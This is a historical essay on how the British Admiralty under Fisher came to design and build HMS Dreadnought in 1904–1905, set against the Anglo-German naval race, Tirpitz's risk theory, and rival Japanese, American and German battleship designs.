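# Britain's Dreadnought decision and the Anglo-German naval race

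## British and German sea power before 1904

The Anglo-German naval race was a competition between Britain and the German Empire to build battleships in the years before the First World War. Britain already had the world's strongest navy when it began HMS *Dreadnought* in 1905. The ship was so much more powerful than earlier battleships that it devalued them all, and Britain owned more of them than any other country. Sondhaus writes in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910* that the new design wiped out Britain's existing advantage and gave Germany a chance to mount a stronger challenge. Understanding why Britain built it anyway requires knowing what Britain's naval lead consisted of and what Germany had already committed to build.

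### Battleships and how governments counted them

A battleship was an armoured ship with the heaviest guns afloat, built to fight other battleships. A fleet that defeated the enemy's battleships, or was too strong to be challenged, could blockade the enemy's ports, stop the enemy's merchant ships and protect its own. Britain needed to protect its shipping partly because by 1900 more than half the calories its people ate came from overseas. Britain also kept no large army at home, so the fleet was its main defence against invasion.

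Every warship design was a compromise between guns, armour, speed and coal, and the figures in Hurd's *The German Fleet* (1915) show how differently the two navies made that compromise. Hurd was a British naval journalist writing in wartime, and his figures are more useful than his opinions of German motives. The British Majestic class of the 1890s is a fair example of what historians now call a pre-dreadnought. Each ship displaced about 15,000 tons and carried four 12-inch guns (measured by the width of the barrel), twelve quick-firing 6-inch guns and a number of small ones. It could steam at eighteen knots and had room for 1,850 tons of coal. The German Wörth class of the same period carried six 11-inch guns on less than 10,000 tons, but had room for only 680 tons of coal, which limited it to waters close to home.

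The next German battleships had main guns of only 9.4 inches, plus eighteen 5.9-inch guns. German designers relied on the volume of fire from quick-firing guns, and they wanted ships small enough for the Kiel Canal, which joins the Baltic to the North Sea. After 1900 they moved to ships of nearly 13,000 tons with four 11-inch guns. Hurd regards these as the first German ships fit to fight in line against any foreign battleship.

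Governments measured naval strength mostly by counting ships. Hansard (1904), the official record of Parliament's proceedings, shows that Parliament ordered a yearly return of the ships built or under construction in seven fleets, with each ship's launch date, displacement and guns. The Admiralty, the ministry that ran the Royal Navy, sorted battleships into first, second and third class. Ernest Pretyman, a junior Admiralty minister, confirmed in Hansard for 7 March 1904 that the official standard for comparison with other powers covered only battleships, not cruisers.

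Such counts could be very misleading. In May 1904 Pretyman said that Britain had 65 battleships built and building, and that France and Germany together had 74 (Hansard, 16 May). But 59 of the British ships were first-class, whereas Germany, by the figures Pretyman gave in March (Hansard), had 14 first-class ships out of 30. Comparing totals works only when the ships are roughly alike, and a much stronger type of battleship would make the comparison meaningless.

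### How Britain decided what to build

Two men led the Admiralty. The First Lord was a politician with a seat in the cabinet, and the First Sea Lord, called the Senior Naval Lord until 1904, was an admiral and the professional head of the navy. Neither could order a battleship on his own authority because, according to the naval history site Navy General Board, only the cabinet could authorise the money. Each spring the government put its naval estimates to the House of Commons. These set the number of new ships, so the government could raise or cut the programme every year. The estimates for 1904–05 came to £36,899,000 and provided for two battleships, four armoured cruisers, fourteen destroyers and ten submarines, according to the Ashburton Guardian's *British Naval Estimates* (1904).

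Britain was supposed to aim for the two-power standard, under which its navy should at least equal the next two navies combined. This became public policy in 1889 with the Naval Defence Act, for which the government asked the Commons to approve £21.5 million. Hansard for April 1889 records that £10 million was to come from the government's general account over seven years and the rest from the ordinary naval votes over five. The Act paid for eight first-class and two second-class battleships. The First Lord, Lord George Hamilton, promised that by 1894 the navy would equal in fighting power "a combination of any two Navies abroad" (Hansard, *British and Foreign Navies*). Ministers had France and Russia in mind. The Churchill Archives Centre notes that Germany did not then look like a serious threat.

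France and Russia answered the Act with new programmes, and within a few years William White, the Admiralty's chief designer, thought that Britain needed at least six more battleships over two years to keep up the standard. The prime minister, William Gladstone, refused to pay for them and left office in 1894 with the quarrel unresolved. Navy General Board traces the Majestic class to these events. Fifteen years before the *Dreadnought*, Britain had already begun a large building programme to secure its lead, and its rivals had treated it as a reason to build. After the Act ran out, Britain went back to voting money for battleships a year at a time.

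### The German Navy Laws

In the late 1890s Germany's navy was a coast-defence force. Hurd's table gives Britain 54 battleships, France 29, Russia 15, Germany 14 and Italy 13, and only four of the German ships were first-class. The navy minister, Admiral Friedrich von Hollmann, asked for more money year after year, but the Reichstag, the elected parliament, repeatedly cut his requests. He resigned in 1897, and Rear Admiral Alfred Tirpitz succeeded him and ran German naval policy until 1916.

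Tirpitz wrote *The Fleet and Anglo-German Relations*, a private letter, in February 1896, just after Germany had quarrelled with Britain over the Transvaal, a Boer republic in southern Africa. In that quarrel Germany had found that it had no means of applying pressure at sea. Tirpitz had little faith in sending cruisers to hunt British merchant ships, because Germany had no ports abroad while the British had harbours and coal everywhere. If war came soon, he could think of nothing better than a dash into the Thames before the British had finished mobilising, which he admitted would be an act of desperation. But he expected London to treat Germany with respect if Germany had two or three modern squadrons of battleships. He thought naval power was the only "politically versatile" kind of power, since the army could act directly only on Germany's own borders.

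The Navy Law of 1898 fixed the fleet at 19 battleships, two of them in reserve, to be ready in six years. Twelve existing ships counted towards the total, so Germany had to build seven. Early in 1899 Tirpitz assured a Reichstag committee that nobody intended a new plan. Then the Boer War broke out, British warships seized the mail steamer *Bundesrath* off the African coast, and public anger gave him the chance to seek a larger fleet. The Navy Law of 1900 doubled the number of battleships to 38, with two flagships, four squadrons of eight and four ships in reserve, to be completed in 1920. Sondhaus gives the building rate under these laws as three battleships a year. Hurd's more exact list of ships shows that from 1901 Germany began two battleships and one armoured cruiser each year.

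Earlier German governments had drawn up naval programmes lasting ten or twelve years, but the Reichstag had committed itself only to the first year's instalment, and later votes depended on the parties' relations with the government on other questions. Shipyards and makers of guns and armour would not pay for new plant on that basis. Tirpitz's law therefore fixed the size of the fleet, the date by which it should exist and the age at which each ship had to be replaced, which was twenty-five years for battleships. Opponents objected that the Reichstag was giving away its power of the purse. Hurd thinks they were right, since the deputies still voted each year but could no longer refuse the money without breaking their own law.

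Because Germany fixed the size of its fleet by law, the British could read how many battleships it planned to have in 1920. The Germans could not predict British shipbuilding in the same way, since it depended on what the Commons voted each year. The law also limited Tirpitz, who could not slow construction without changing it and had to return to the Reichstag whenever he wanted more ships or much more expensive ones, as he did in 1906, 1908 and 1912.

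### The risk theory

Tirpitz explained the purpose of the larger fleet in a memorandum attached to the bill of 1900, which Hurd prints in English. He argued that a naval war of even one year would ruin German overseas commerce, because a stronger enemy would need only to shut up the German fleet and blockade a few large ports. Cruisers could not prevent this. The 1898 law allowed Germany 42 of them, and Britain had 206 built or building. The battle fleet of 1898 could not prevent it either, because it would have to wait in harbour for a chance to come out and would lose ships it could not replace.

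A fleet equal to Britain's was out of reach, but Tirpitz argued that Germany did not need one. It needed a fleet strong enough that a war would endanger the world position of even the greatest naval power. He reasoned that such a power could not normally concentrate all its ships in one place, and that if it did and won, it would lose too many of them to hold its position against everyone else. He expected a government that understood this to prefer peace. *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (Bönker, 2015) notes that Tirpitz also wanted the fleet as political leverage to make Britain accept Germany as an equal among the world empires.

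In public Tirpitz wrote only of "the adversary with the greatest sea-power", but his staff named England in the Imperial Naval Office's *The "Risk Fleet"* (1900), a draft on securing Germany against an English attack. They estimated that the German battle fleet under the 1898 law was one-third as strong as England's, and that the new law would bring it to two-thirds. Reaching two-thirds mattered because, as Sondhaus explains, naval strategists of the time commonly believed that a fleet two-thirds the size of its opponent had an even chance of winning.

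The German plan depended first on Britain not outbuilding Germany over twenty years. Tirpitz's staff argued that Britain would struggle to do so, because replacing its old ships by 1920 would alone take nearly three times the tonnage of the entire German fleet under the 1898 law, and the Royal Navy was short of recruits. Britain would indeed have to spend heavily just to maintain its fleet, but that didn't prove it couldn't spend more. In the nine years to March 1904, it added more warship tonnage than France, Russia and Germany combined.

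Battleship construction gave Tirpitz's argument some support. From 1900 to 1904 Britain laid down 13 battleships and Germany 10, according to Hansard (1905), a better ratio for Germany than two to three. But Britain was also putting much of its effort into armoured cruisers. According to Hurd's list, it began 35 between 1897 and 1905, while Germany began five. An alarmed British government could shift much of that money and yard space to battleships.

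The theory also depended on Britain staying on bad terms with France and Russia. If Britain came to terms with them, it could bring its distant squadrons home, and no third navy would be waiting to exploit its losses after a victory over Germany. Tirpitz had seen part of this danger, warning in the 1896 letter that Britain could offer Russia considerable concessions at Germany's expense, in East Asia for instance.

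While it was being built, the German fleet would be large enough to alarm Britain but too small to survive a battle. German leaders feared that the British would repeat their 1807 attack on Copenhagen, when they carried off the Danish fleet. To get through this period, Tirpitz asked for ships in stages, stayed vague about the final aim and, according to Sondhaus, refused to negotiate with Britain until the programme was complete. This refusal would make every later attempt at an agreement harder.

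The programme ran to 1920 and replaced battleships after twenty-five years, so it also made sense only if a battleship stayed useful for about that long. This condition does not appear in the memorandum.

### The balance in 1904

The table gives figures that Pretyman confirmed or supplied in spring 1904. The numbers laid down come from Hansard for 7 March, the numbers under construction from 15 April, and the tonnage from 12 April. A dash means that the answer did not cover that navy.

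| Navy | Battleships laid down, 1889 to February 1904 | Battleships under construction, April 1904 | Tonnage added to the navy, nine years to March 1904 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 50 | 8 | 933,147 |
| France | 22 | – | 344,484 |
| Russia | 26 | 9 | 263,111 |
| Germany | 27 | 8 | 239,927 |
| United States | – | 13 | – |

The German total in the first column appears to include about seven coast-defence ships of some 3,500 tons each. With them, Russia and Germany together had laid down 53 ships, which puts Britain three short of the two-power standard. Without them, the next two navies are Russia and France, with 48 ships together, and Britain is ahead by two, the number of battleships it had just bought from Chile.

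The second column matters more because it shows that Britain's superiority lay in the ships it already had. Britain was building no more battleships than Germany, and fewer than Russia or the United States.

Diplomacy had improved Britain's position a good deal. In their alliance of 1902, Britain and Japan each promised to help the other if it was at war with two powers at once, so Britain could consider bringing battleships home from Chinese waters. In April 1904 Britain and France settled their colonial disputes in the Entente Cordiale. One of the conditions of the risk theory was already weakening, four years after the second Navy Law. But the Admiralty still counted French ships as potential opponents, because the Entente was not an alliance. Its officials wrote in February 1906, "Ententes may vanish – battleships remain the surest pledges" (quoted in *The Franco-Russian Naval Threat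 in British Naval Thinking, 1899-1906*).

Historians disagree about how much Germany mattered to the Admiralty before 1904. Arthur Marder, whose history of the navy in this period appeared in 1961, thought that German expansion shaped British naval thinking from about 1900. Later scholars, including Nicholas Lambert and Jon Sumida, have argued that France and Russia remained the main concern until about 1906, and Bönker dates the shift to Germany later still. *The Franco-Russian Naval Threat* offers evidence against these later dates. British attachés reported that Russian yards were slow, that Russian crews were seldom at sea, and that French building plans changed with every minister. Lord Selborne, the First Lord, wrote in 1901 that Britain "ought certainly to defeat France and Russia".

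Commanders in the Mediterranean, who would have had to fight, were much less sure, but they also had a reason to ask for more ships. The Admiralty was probably watching Germany well before 1906. In October 1902 Selborne told the cabinet that the make-up of the new German fleet pointed to a possible war with Britain. Tirpitz (1920), in *England and the German Fleet*, recalled the British not taking his programme seriously in its first years, but this may be truer of the public and much of the government than of Selborne.

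None of this had yet changed what Britain built. The two battleships in the 1904–05 estimates, *Lord Nelson* and *Agamemnon*, were pre-dreadnoughts, and they were still on order when Admiral Sir John Fisher became First Sea Lord in October 1904.

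## How the Admiralty chose the Dreadnought, 1904–1905

Fisher took office on 20 October 1904, and by March 1905 the Admiralty had chosen the design for the *Dreadnought*, which would supersede the two battleships it had on order. Histories usually associate the ship with 1906, when it was launched and completed. The earlier date of the decision rules out some of the reasons people have given for it. Fisher liked to cite the battle of Tsushima, in which a faster Japanese fleet outmanoeuvred and destroyed a Russian one, but that battle was in May 1905, two months after his committee had reported.

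### Fisher and the cost of the navy

Sir John Fisher was 63 and commander-in-chief at Portsmouth when the government promoted him. He had joined the navy at 13, spent five years as Controller, the Admiralty's head of shipbuilding and equipment, and commanded the Mediterranean Fleet. He wrote constantly to ministers and journalists, not always truthfully. Matthew Wright, writing for Navy General Board in 2024, warns that Fisher's slogans, exaggerations and lies can support almost any theory about him. Wright puts more trust in the official papers, which Fisher's colleagues helped to shape.

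The cost of the navy rose from about £24 million in 1899 to nearly £37 million in 1904–05. Selborne, the First Lord, told the Sea Lords to start from the money available instead of drawing up ideal plans and then looking for the funds: "Here is a sovereign; How much can we squeeze out of it". According to Ross, in *HMS Dreadnought (1906)*, Fisher differed from most admirals in believing that the country needed these savings. He still wanted Britain to remain supreme at sea, so he looked for a cheaper way to do it.

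The historian Keith McLay divides Fisher's programme into four reforms. The first, common training for engineers and other officers, dated from 1902, when Fisher was Second Sea Lord. He then got rid of old ships and used their sailors to keep two-fifths of a full crew permanently aboard each reserve ship. He also brought more of the fleet home and introduced the new battleship.

Pretyman, the junior Admiralty minister, explained to the Commons on 6 March 1905 how these measures were connected (Hansard). Fast armoured cruisers and wireless telegraphy allowed the Admiralty to keep its strength near home and send it where needed, so it could do without many weak ships on distant stations. About 160 ships were leaving the first line. Some would be scrapped. Others, which a naval officer had called "llamas" because they were neither sheep nor goats, would lie at moorings without maintenance, to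 be made ready in about three months if war came.

The naval estimates for 1905–06 fell by £3.5 million, to £33.4 million. George McCrae, a Liberal member, pointed out that £1 million of the fall came from not having to buy two Chilean battleships again. Pretyman insisted that efficiency had decided the building programme and that economy had come second. This is hard to accept in full, because Selborne had called reductions "most important for the stability of national finance and credit".

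### "Naval Necessities"

In May 1904, while still at Portsmouth, Fisher had set out the fleet he wanted. He circulated a paper called "Naval Necessities" to seven advisers: five naval captains, a naval architect and a marine engineer. Apart from a few special vessels, he wanted the navy to build only four types: a 21-knot battleship, a 25-knot armoured cruiser, a 36-knot destroyer and a submarine able to work in the open ocean.

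The list included a battleship, although Fisher declared battleships useless in the same paper. He argued that in the past only another battleship could sink a battleship, but that fast torpedo craft and submarines could now do it and were cheap enough for even a small navy. Selborne wrote in the margin that the Japanese, then at war with Russia, did not seem to agree that the battleship was dead. Fisher justified his own battleship by saying that its speed and guns really made it an armoured cruiser.

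Ross's explanation is political. Fisher admitted in the same set of papers that it might be too early to abolish battleships, and if the navy kept building them, he wanted them as close to his ideal as possible. In 1904 he still preferred 9.2- or 10-inch guns, which fired faster than 12-inch guns and could pierce most armour from beyond the effective range of an enemy's 6-inch guns.

### The Committee on Designs

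Almost as soon as he became First Sea Lord, Fisher asked Sir Philip Watts, the Director of Naval Construction, for a fast battleship with guns of one size. Watts's deputy, J. H. Narbeth, replied with alternative designs on 22 November 1904. *The Development of HMS Dreadnought* quotes Norman Friedman's history of British battleships, which describes one of them as a ship of 16,000 tons with eight 12-inch guns and the armour of a *Lord Nelson*. Watts and Narbeth had already sketched ships with a uniform heavy armament in 1902 and 1903, and the Admiralty had turned down a proposal to give the *Lord Nelson* class only 12-inch guns.

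Fisher then persuaded the Board of Admiralty that the next battleship should have 12-inch guns and a speed of at least 21 knots. The Committee on Designs began work only after that, in January 1905. Fisher chose all its members and presided over it. *The Design and Construction of the Battleship Dreadnought* (Brown, 1980) lists Prince Louis of Battenberg, John Jellicoe, Reginald Bacon and Watts among the members. Jellicoe and Bacon had also been among the seven advisers of the previous May.

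The committee could decide how to arrange the guns, what engines to use and how to protect the ship, but it could not recommend a smaller battleship, a mixed armament or no battleship at all. Pretyman told the Commons that this was good practice because naval officers should state their requirements before the designers started. He also praised the First Sea Lord's presence on such committees because it "short-circuits" business. With the committee's options limited and new rules requiring the other Sea Lords to consult Fisher on everything important, nobody inside the Admiralty was well placed to ask whether Britain should build the ship. Edmund Robertson, a Liberal who had spoken for the Admiralty ten years earlier, recalled in Hansard's *Navy Estimates 1905-6* that the First Sea Lord had then been only the first among equals.

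The committee did serious work within its limits. On 18 January it chose turbines over piston engines. It rejected placing one turret to fire over another, because the blast would have struck the men aiming the lower guns through open sighting hoods. It also added steel walls inside the hull to shield the ammunition from underwater explosions, after the Russian battleship *Tsesarevich* had apparently survived a torpedo thanks to a similar wall. To offset the weight, the designers took an inch off the waterline armour belt.

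The war in the Far East also helped the case for the largest guns. At the battle of the Yellow Sea in August 1904, the fleets exchanged fire at about 14,000 yards, much farther than navies had expected. Captain William Pakenham, the British naval attaché in Japan, reported that 12-inch shells made such a strong impression that 10-inch shells went unnoticed. Wright gives more weight to a long technical comparison of the two guns that the committee had. Fisher accepted 12-inch guns for the battleship and reluctantly agreed to put them in the new cruisers as well.

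The committee reported in March 1905. On 10 April Sir Henry Campbell-Bannerman, the Liberal leader, asked whether Parliament could see the report or at least the terms of reference. According to Hansard, Pretyman replied that the Admiralty was acting on the report and would publish neither. Hansard did not record the arrival of a memorandum with details of the 1905–06 ships until 28 June 1906, more than four months after the Dreadnought's launch. James Thursfield, naval correspondent of *The Times* and usually a supporter of Fisher, complained that the public should have been able to debate the design before the country spent more on it. Selborne, the minister who had approved the programme, was already leaving for a post in South Africa when the Commons began debating it.

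### Why one size of gun

Many officers in 1900 expected quick-firing guns of around 6 inches to decide a battle, since heavy guns fired slowly and seldom hit. That expectation depended on fighting at close range. Bacon's list of the developments behind the *Dreadnought*, reproduced in Weapons and Warfare, begins with the torpedo because improved torpedoes made close range dangerous. Better gunnery training made longer ranges practical, and by the early 1900s British and American gunnery officers were preparing to fight at 6,000 yards, about three nautical miles.

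At that distance gunners had to estimate the range, fire, watch where the shells splashed and then correct their aim. The *Dreadnought*'s guns fired an 850-pound shell at 2,725 feet a second. Even without slowing down, the shell would have taken more than six seconds to cover 6,000 yards, and both ships were moving during that time. A single splash was a poor guide, because shells from the same gun scatter even when the aim stays the same. Several shells fired together were much more useful. If some fell short of the target and others beyond it, the range was about right.

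Mixing guns of different sizes made this method very difficult. A 9.2-inch gun and a 12-inch gun need different elevations to reach the same distance, and their shells take different times to get there, so the observer had to know which splash came from which gun. From three miles away he often could not tell. The captain could order the smaller guns to stop and lose the advantage of their faster fire, or let them continue and leave the observer guessing. If the guns were all the same size, the observer could use one set of corrections for all of them.

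The *Dreadnought* had ten 12-inch guns in five turrets, placed so that eight could fire to either side. Observers high on the foremast watched the splashes and measured the range. They passed their readings to a room deep in the ship, where a mechanical calculator and a special clock tracked changes in the range, and electrical instruments sent the result to the turrets. The designers put the foremast behind the forward funnel, so hot smoke blew over the observers, a fault the navy never corrected.

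Economy was also an argument for a single type of gun. The ship needed only one kind of heavy shell and one set of spare parts, and Ross thinks these savings probably mattered at least as much as the guns' performance when Fisher and his advisers settled the armament. In a January 1907 summary of his policy, Fisher gave cost-effectiveness as the ship's main advantage. He had good reason to stress this to a Liberal government anxious to spend less, but the argument also fits his interest in a uniform armament in 1904, before he had settled on 12-inch guns.

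### Turbines and what was still untried

Earlier battleships used piston engines, which were heavy, needed lengthy overhauls in port and tended to break down if run at full speed for long. In a turbine, steam pushes against blades on a shaft, turning the shaft directly. Charles Parsons invented his steam turbine in 1884 and demonstrated it in 1897, when his small yacht *Turbinia* raced through a naval review at up to 34 knots. By 1905 turbines had powered two British destroyers and several small passenger ships, but no large warship.

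The committee estimated that turbines would save 1,100 tons of displacement. Turbines also let the ship keep up a high speed for long periods, which may have mattered more in practice than an extra knot on a short trial. Vickers, the main contractor for the machinery, had no experience of large turbines and obtained some of them from Parsons's company.

Fisher's committee was therefore combining a new type of engine with an armament that no navy had tried at sea, and both depended on methods of fire control that were still developing. On its trials in October 1906 the ship reached 21.6 knots. It then crossed the Atlantic, averaging 17 knots from Gibraltar to Trinidad and 19 knots on the way back to Portsmouth, which no battleship had done before. Bacon, who commanded it, reported that nobody on the committee had dared hope for so much success. He had been a member of the committee and Fisher's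 assistant, so he was not neutral, but the speeds support his view. The voyage also showed that the ship needed new steering engines and better cooling for its ammunition stores.

The table compares the *Dreadnought* with the *Lord Nelson* class, which British yards were building at the same time.

| | *Lord Nelson* class | *Dreadnought* |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy guns | Four 12-inch | Ten 12-inch |
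| Intermediate guns | Ten 9.2-inch | None |
| 12-inch guns able to fire to one side | Four | Eight |
| Engines | Piston | Turbine |
| Designed speed | 18 knots | 21 knots |
| Displacement, fully loaded | About 17,800 tons | 20,730 tons |
| Cost | About £1.5 million | £1.67–1.79 million |

The *Dreadnought* cost a tenth to a fifth more than the older ship, but it could fire twice as many 12-inch guns to one side and was three knots faster. The gap in total firepower was smaller, since the older ship could also fire five 9.2-inch guns to each side. Protection did not improve in the same way. The thickest part of the *Dreadnought*'s belt rose only two feet above the water at normal load and was completely submerged when the ship was full of coal.

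Lord Brassey, who published a well-known naval yearbook, doubted the trend towards bigger ships. In 1905 he calculated that the price of two large battleships would buy three of medium size, which together would carry more guns. He thought the navy was concentrating too much of its strength in too few ships. His argument was reasonable as long as a medium ship's guns could hit at the range where the battle took place, but Fisher's advisers had come to doubt that they could.

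### A year and a day

Portsmouth Dockyard laid the *Dreadnought*'s keel on 2 October 1905. King Edward VII launched the ship on 10 February 1906, and it went to sea for its first trials on 3 October 1906. This is the origin of the claim that Britain built the ship in a year and a day. It joined the fleet on 11 December, a little over fourteen months after the keel was laid.

From May 1905, before the ship's official start, the dockyard spent about 6,000 man-weeks collecting material and preparing parts of the hull. The designers had simplified the internal structure and used a few standard types of steel plate, which differed only in thickness. Once building officially began, the workforce grew from 1,100 to 3,000. The men had worked 48 hours a week on earlier ships, but the dockyard now required 69, from six in the morning to six in the evening, six days a week, with half an hour for lunch.

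In April 1906 White, the former chief designer, attacked the Dreadnought's rapid construction. He argued that the Admiralty could have kept to its timetable only by using parts paid for under earlier estimates, so its cost figure of £1,680,000 was far too low. He also expected the rush to disrupt other work and thought the yards could never repeat it. White disliked Fisher, and Fisher counted him among the critics he called the "syndicate of discontent".

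John Abbatiello repeats part of the accusation in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, writing that the builders used guns and turrets already completed for other ships. But the Admiralty ordered the guns and turrets only in July 1905, so it is more likely that the *Dreadnought* was given priority while the *Lord Nelson* class waited. White was right about the timetable. Ross agrees that the navy could not have kept up such a pace, since British yards normally took two years to build a large warship and were organised accordingly.

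The claim of a year and a day was partly publicity, since it left out five months of preparation beforehand and two months of trials and finishing afterwards. The ship took about nineteen months from the first work in May 1905 to completion, which was still very fast. The first two American ships of the type took more than three years from keel-laying to completion.

In March 1905 Pretyman had argued that a ship built quickly would contain more recent improvements, need fewer expensive alterations, and give the navy a fighting ship sooner for the money spent. Ideally, he said, the navy would build and test each new ship before starting the next. The *Dreadnought* was not built fast enough for that. The Admiralty had committed itself to three turbine cruisers before the battleship went to sea, and it presented the next year's estimates in March 1906, seven months before the first trials.

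Fisher also wanted to impress other navies. Ross thinks he hoped to stun rivals into hesitating over their own programmes, which may explain why the dockyard screened the ship from view on the slip and the Admiralty then emphasised how quickly it had been built. Lord Cawdor, Selborne's successor as First Lord, made building speed official policy in a December 1905 paper. According to a summary in the press cable *Our British Navy*, he argued that Britain needed to build four large armoured ships a year, could easily build more if other powers increased their fleets, and could always overtake those powers, however formidable their programmes looked.

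This was an argument for spending less, since a country that can catch up quickly needs to order fewer ships in advance. The historian John Brooks has argued that it was also a reason to let other countries innovate first and then outbuild them, which had been the Admiralty's usual policy.

### The cruisers and submarines

The 1905–06 estimates provided for one battleship, the *Dreadnought*, and four armoured cruisers. The government later dropped one cruiser, and the other three became the *Invincible*, *Inflexible* and *Indomitable*. The navy did not officially call them battlecruisers until 1911. Each had eight 12-inch guns and a designed speed of 25 knots, but its armour belt was at most six inches thick. One of these cruisers cost about £1.7 million, as much as the *Dreadnought*.

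Fisher expected to save money by replacing several kinds of ship with two. The navy kept battleships to prevent an invasion, small cruisers to police the empire and armoured cruisers to protect trade. Fisher wanted submarines and torpedo craft to guard the waters around Britain, which he thought were becoming too dangerous for a battle fleet. Squadrons of very fast armoured cruisers, directed by wireless from London, would police the empire and protect trade. They could reach distant seas quickly and would be strong enough to destroy the French and Russian cruisers that threatened British merchant ships.

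Submarines were improving quickly. Pretyman told the Commons that the first British boats had engines of 150 horsepower and made seven and a half knots on the surface, while the newest had 850 horsepower and made thirteen. The navy had eighteen, with another ten well advanced, and he put the price of one at about £50,000. More than thirty could have been built for the price of one *Dreadnought*. He thought submarines by day and torpedo boats by night might one day close whole areas of sea to large ships. But a boat with a range of 500 miles still fell far short of the ocean-going submarine in "Naval Necessities".

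The committee's choice of guns left cruisers such as the *Invincible* unable to safely face ships with similar guns. Fisher had expected the cruisers to carry medium guns, and his specification called for armour covering as much of the ship as on a battleship, with eight inches beside the turrets. The committee gave them 12-inch guns, and the final design had less armour than he had asked for. Jellicoe believed that a ship needed at least 11 inches of armour to withstand 12-inch shells at 6,000 yards.

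Fisher wanted these cruisers so much that it is surprising he put all his energy into hurrying the battleship. Ross suggests that he used the *Dreadnought* to demonstrate turbines and a uniform armament to people who still measured naval strength in battleships. He could also speed up work much more easily at Portsmouth, a royal dockyard he had once run, than at a private yard such as Armstrong's, which built the *Invincible*. Ross adds that Armstrong's draughtsmen designed the *Invincible*, so Fisher could hardly have taken the design elsewhere, but Wright credits the final design to Watts. The evidence for all this is mostly circumstantial, though it includes a 1908 letter in which Fisher recalled that he alone had wanted to go straight to the battlecruiser.

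The plan, if it was one, worked badly for him. The first of the cruisers was not ready for evaluation until the autumn of 1908, nearly two years after the *Dreadnought* had joined the fleet, and by then the public assumed the battleship was the type he favoured.

Fisher tried to merge the two types before the *Dreadnought* was afloat. On 2 December 1905 Watts sketched X4, a ship with the *Dreadnought*'s ten guns and similar armour but a speed of 24 knots. A new committee of officers, again chosen by Fisher, rejected it. X4 needed three-gun turrets, which Britain did not yet make, and it was so large that three would have cost as much as four *Dreadnoughts*. The committee also did not want to make the *Dreadnought* obsolete "until we possess sufficient superiority in modern Armoured Vessels over other countries".

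## Whether rivals would have built it anyway

The officers who rejected X4 did not want to make the *Dreadnought* obsolete too soon. The same objection had applied with more force in early 1905 to the *Dreadnought* itself, which threatened to make Britain's existing battleships obsolete. The usual answer is that other navies were about to build such a ship anyway, so Britain lost nothing by going first. This justifies the decision only if other navies were close to building one, and it explains the decision only if the Admiralty believed they were and acted on that belief. There is good evidence that some navies were moving towards one, but much less that Fisher's Admiralty knew this or that it affected the choice.

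### The idea in print

In 1903 the Italian naval designer Vittorio Cuniberti published plans in the yearbook *Jane's Fighting Ships* for what he called an ideal battleship for the British fleet. It had a main armament of twelve 12-inch guns and was meant to be fast enough to overtake any enemy and force a fight. This was the first widely known proposal for an all-big-gun battleship, one whose heavy guns were all the same size. But Americans had been thinking about the idea since 1901, according to the naval history blog Naval Gazing. In 1903 Lieutenant Homer Poundstone of the US Navy also argued for twelve 11-inch guns in an American professional journal. The Admiralty's designers had made their sketches by August of that year.

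Published designs are weak evidence that anyone was going to build an all-big-gun battleship. Cuniberti's own navy was building the smaller *Regina Elena* class, which was very fast but had only two 12-inch guns. The Admiralty had turned down an all-12-inch *Lord Nelson*. A government that wanted such a ship needed well over a million pounds, a long enough slip and a supply of heavy guns, which took longer to make than most of the hull. Orders and keel-layings are better evidence of what rivals would have built.

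### Japan and the United States

Japan laid down the battleship *Satsuma* in May 1905, nearly five months before Portsmouth began the *Dreadnought*. The Japanese planned to arm it with twelve 12-inch guns, but they were short of money and of guns that size, so they completed it with four 12-inch and twelve 10-inch guns. Their gunners still had the problem of telling apart the splashes from shells of the two sizes. The ship was not ready until 1910.

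Herwig, in *New Course*, writes that Japan's decision to build two ships of 20,000 tons "naturally affected" Fisher's decision to lay down the *Dreadnought*. The timing makes this possible, since Japan ordered the ships during its war with Russia and Britain had an observant attaché with the Japanese fleet. But Fisher had asked for a uniform armament in May 1904, for reasons of his own. Japan was also Britain's ally, and a stronger Japanese fleet in the Pacific did not threaten Britain's lead over Germany in the North Sea, so it was a poor reason to give up that lead.

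The American ships are better evidence that the type was coming. Wright notes that the US Navy's General Board was already working on the idea in 1904, and in March 1905 Congress authorised two battleships, the *South Carolina* and the *Michigan*, of no more than 16,000 tons. To fit the limit, the designers put eight 12-inch guns in four turrets along the middle of the ship, with two turrets raised to fire over the others. Fisher's committee had rejected that arrangement because of the blast from the raised guns. It let the American ships fire all eight heavy guns to either side, as many as the *Dreadnought*, which carried ten. But they kept piston engines and were more than two knots slower.

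The historian John Brooks argued in 2007 that Britain's position in early 1905 was strong and improving. He said that only America was working towards an all-big-gun battleship, and that its design was small and its progress rather slow. He is right that the Americans were slow, since they laid their first keels in December 1906, the month the *Dreadnought* joined the fleet. But he says too little about Japan, which had intended to build such a ship and failed only because it lacked the guns and money.

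France and Russia were much further behind. France's next six battleships had mixed armaments, and it did not begin an all-big-gun ship until 1910. Russia began its first in 1909.

| | *Dreadnought* | *Satsuma* | *South Carolina* | *Nassau* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Britain | Japan | United States | Germany |
| Heavy guns | Ten 12-inch | Twelve 12-inch planned; four 12-inch and twelve 10-inch fitted | Eight 12-inch | Twelve 11-inch |
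| Heavy guns able to fire to one side | Eight | Four 12-inch and six 10-inch | Eight | Eight |
| Engines | Turbine | Piston | Piston | Piston |
| Keel laid | October 1905 | May 1905 | December 1906 | Mid-1907 |
| Completed | December 1906 | 1910 | 1910 | 1909 |

### German designs before and after January 1905

Germany is the most important case because it became Britain's rival in the naval race. Brooks argued that the Germans would not consider a battleship with more than four 11-inch guns until they had news of the *Dreadnought*. The history of the *Nassau* class, Germany's first dreadnoughts, lets us check this claim almost month by month.

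German designers started work on the class in 1903, for ships that Germany planned to begin in 1906. In December 1903 Kaiser Wilhelm II, who liked to design warships, suggested a ship of about 13,300 tons with four 11-inch and eight 8.3-inch guns. The designers drew three versions and concluded that they were hardly better than the *Deutschland* class then under construction. In February 1904 Wilhelm asked for a larger ship with ten medium guns, of either 8.3 or 9.4 inches. By the end of April the Imperial Naval Office was comparing three projects, each of which combined a main battery of 11-inch guns with twelve 8.3-inch, sixteen 8.3-inch or eight 9.4-inch guns.

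The office preferred a design with twelve 8.3-inch guns, partly because the sixteen-gun ship would have been too wide for the Kiel Canal. The Kaiser approved a version of this design in May 1904 and an improved one on 7 January 1905. At that point, Germany planned to make its next battleship a bigger pre-dreadnought, much like the *Lord Nelson*.

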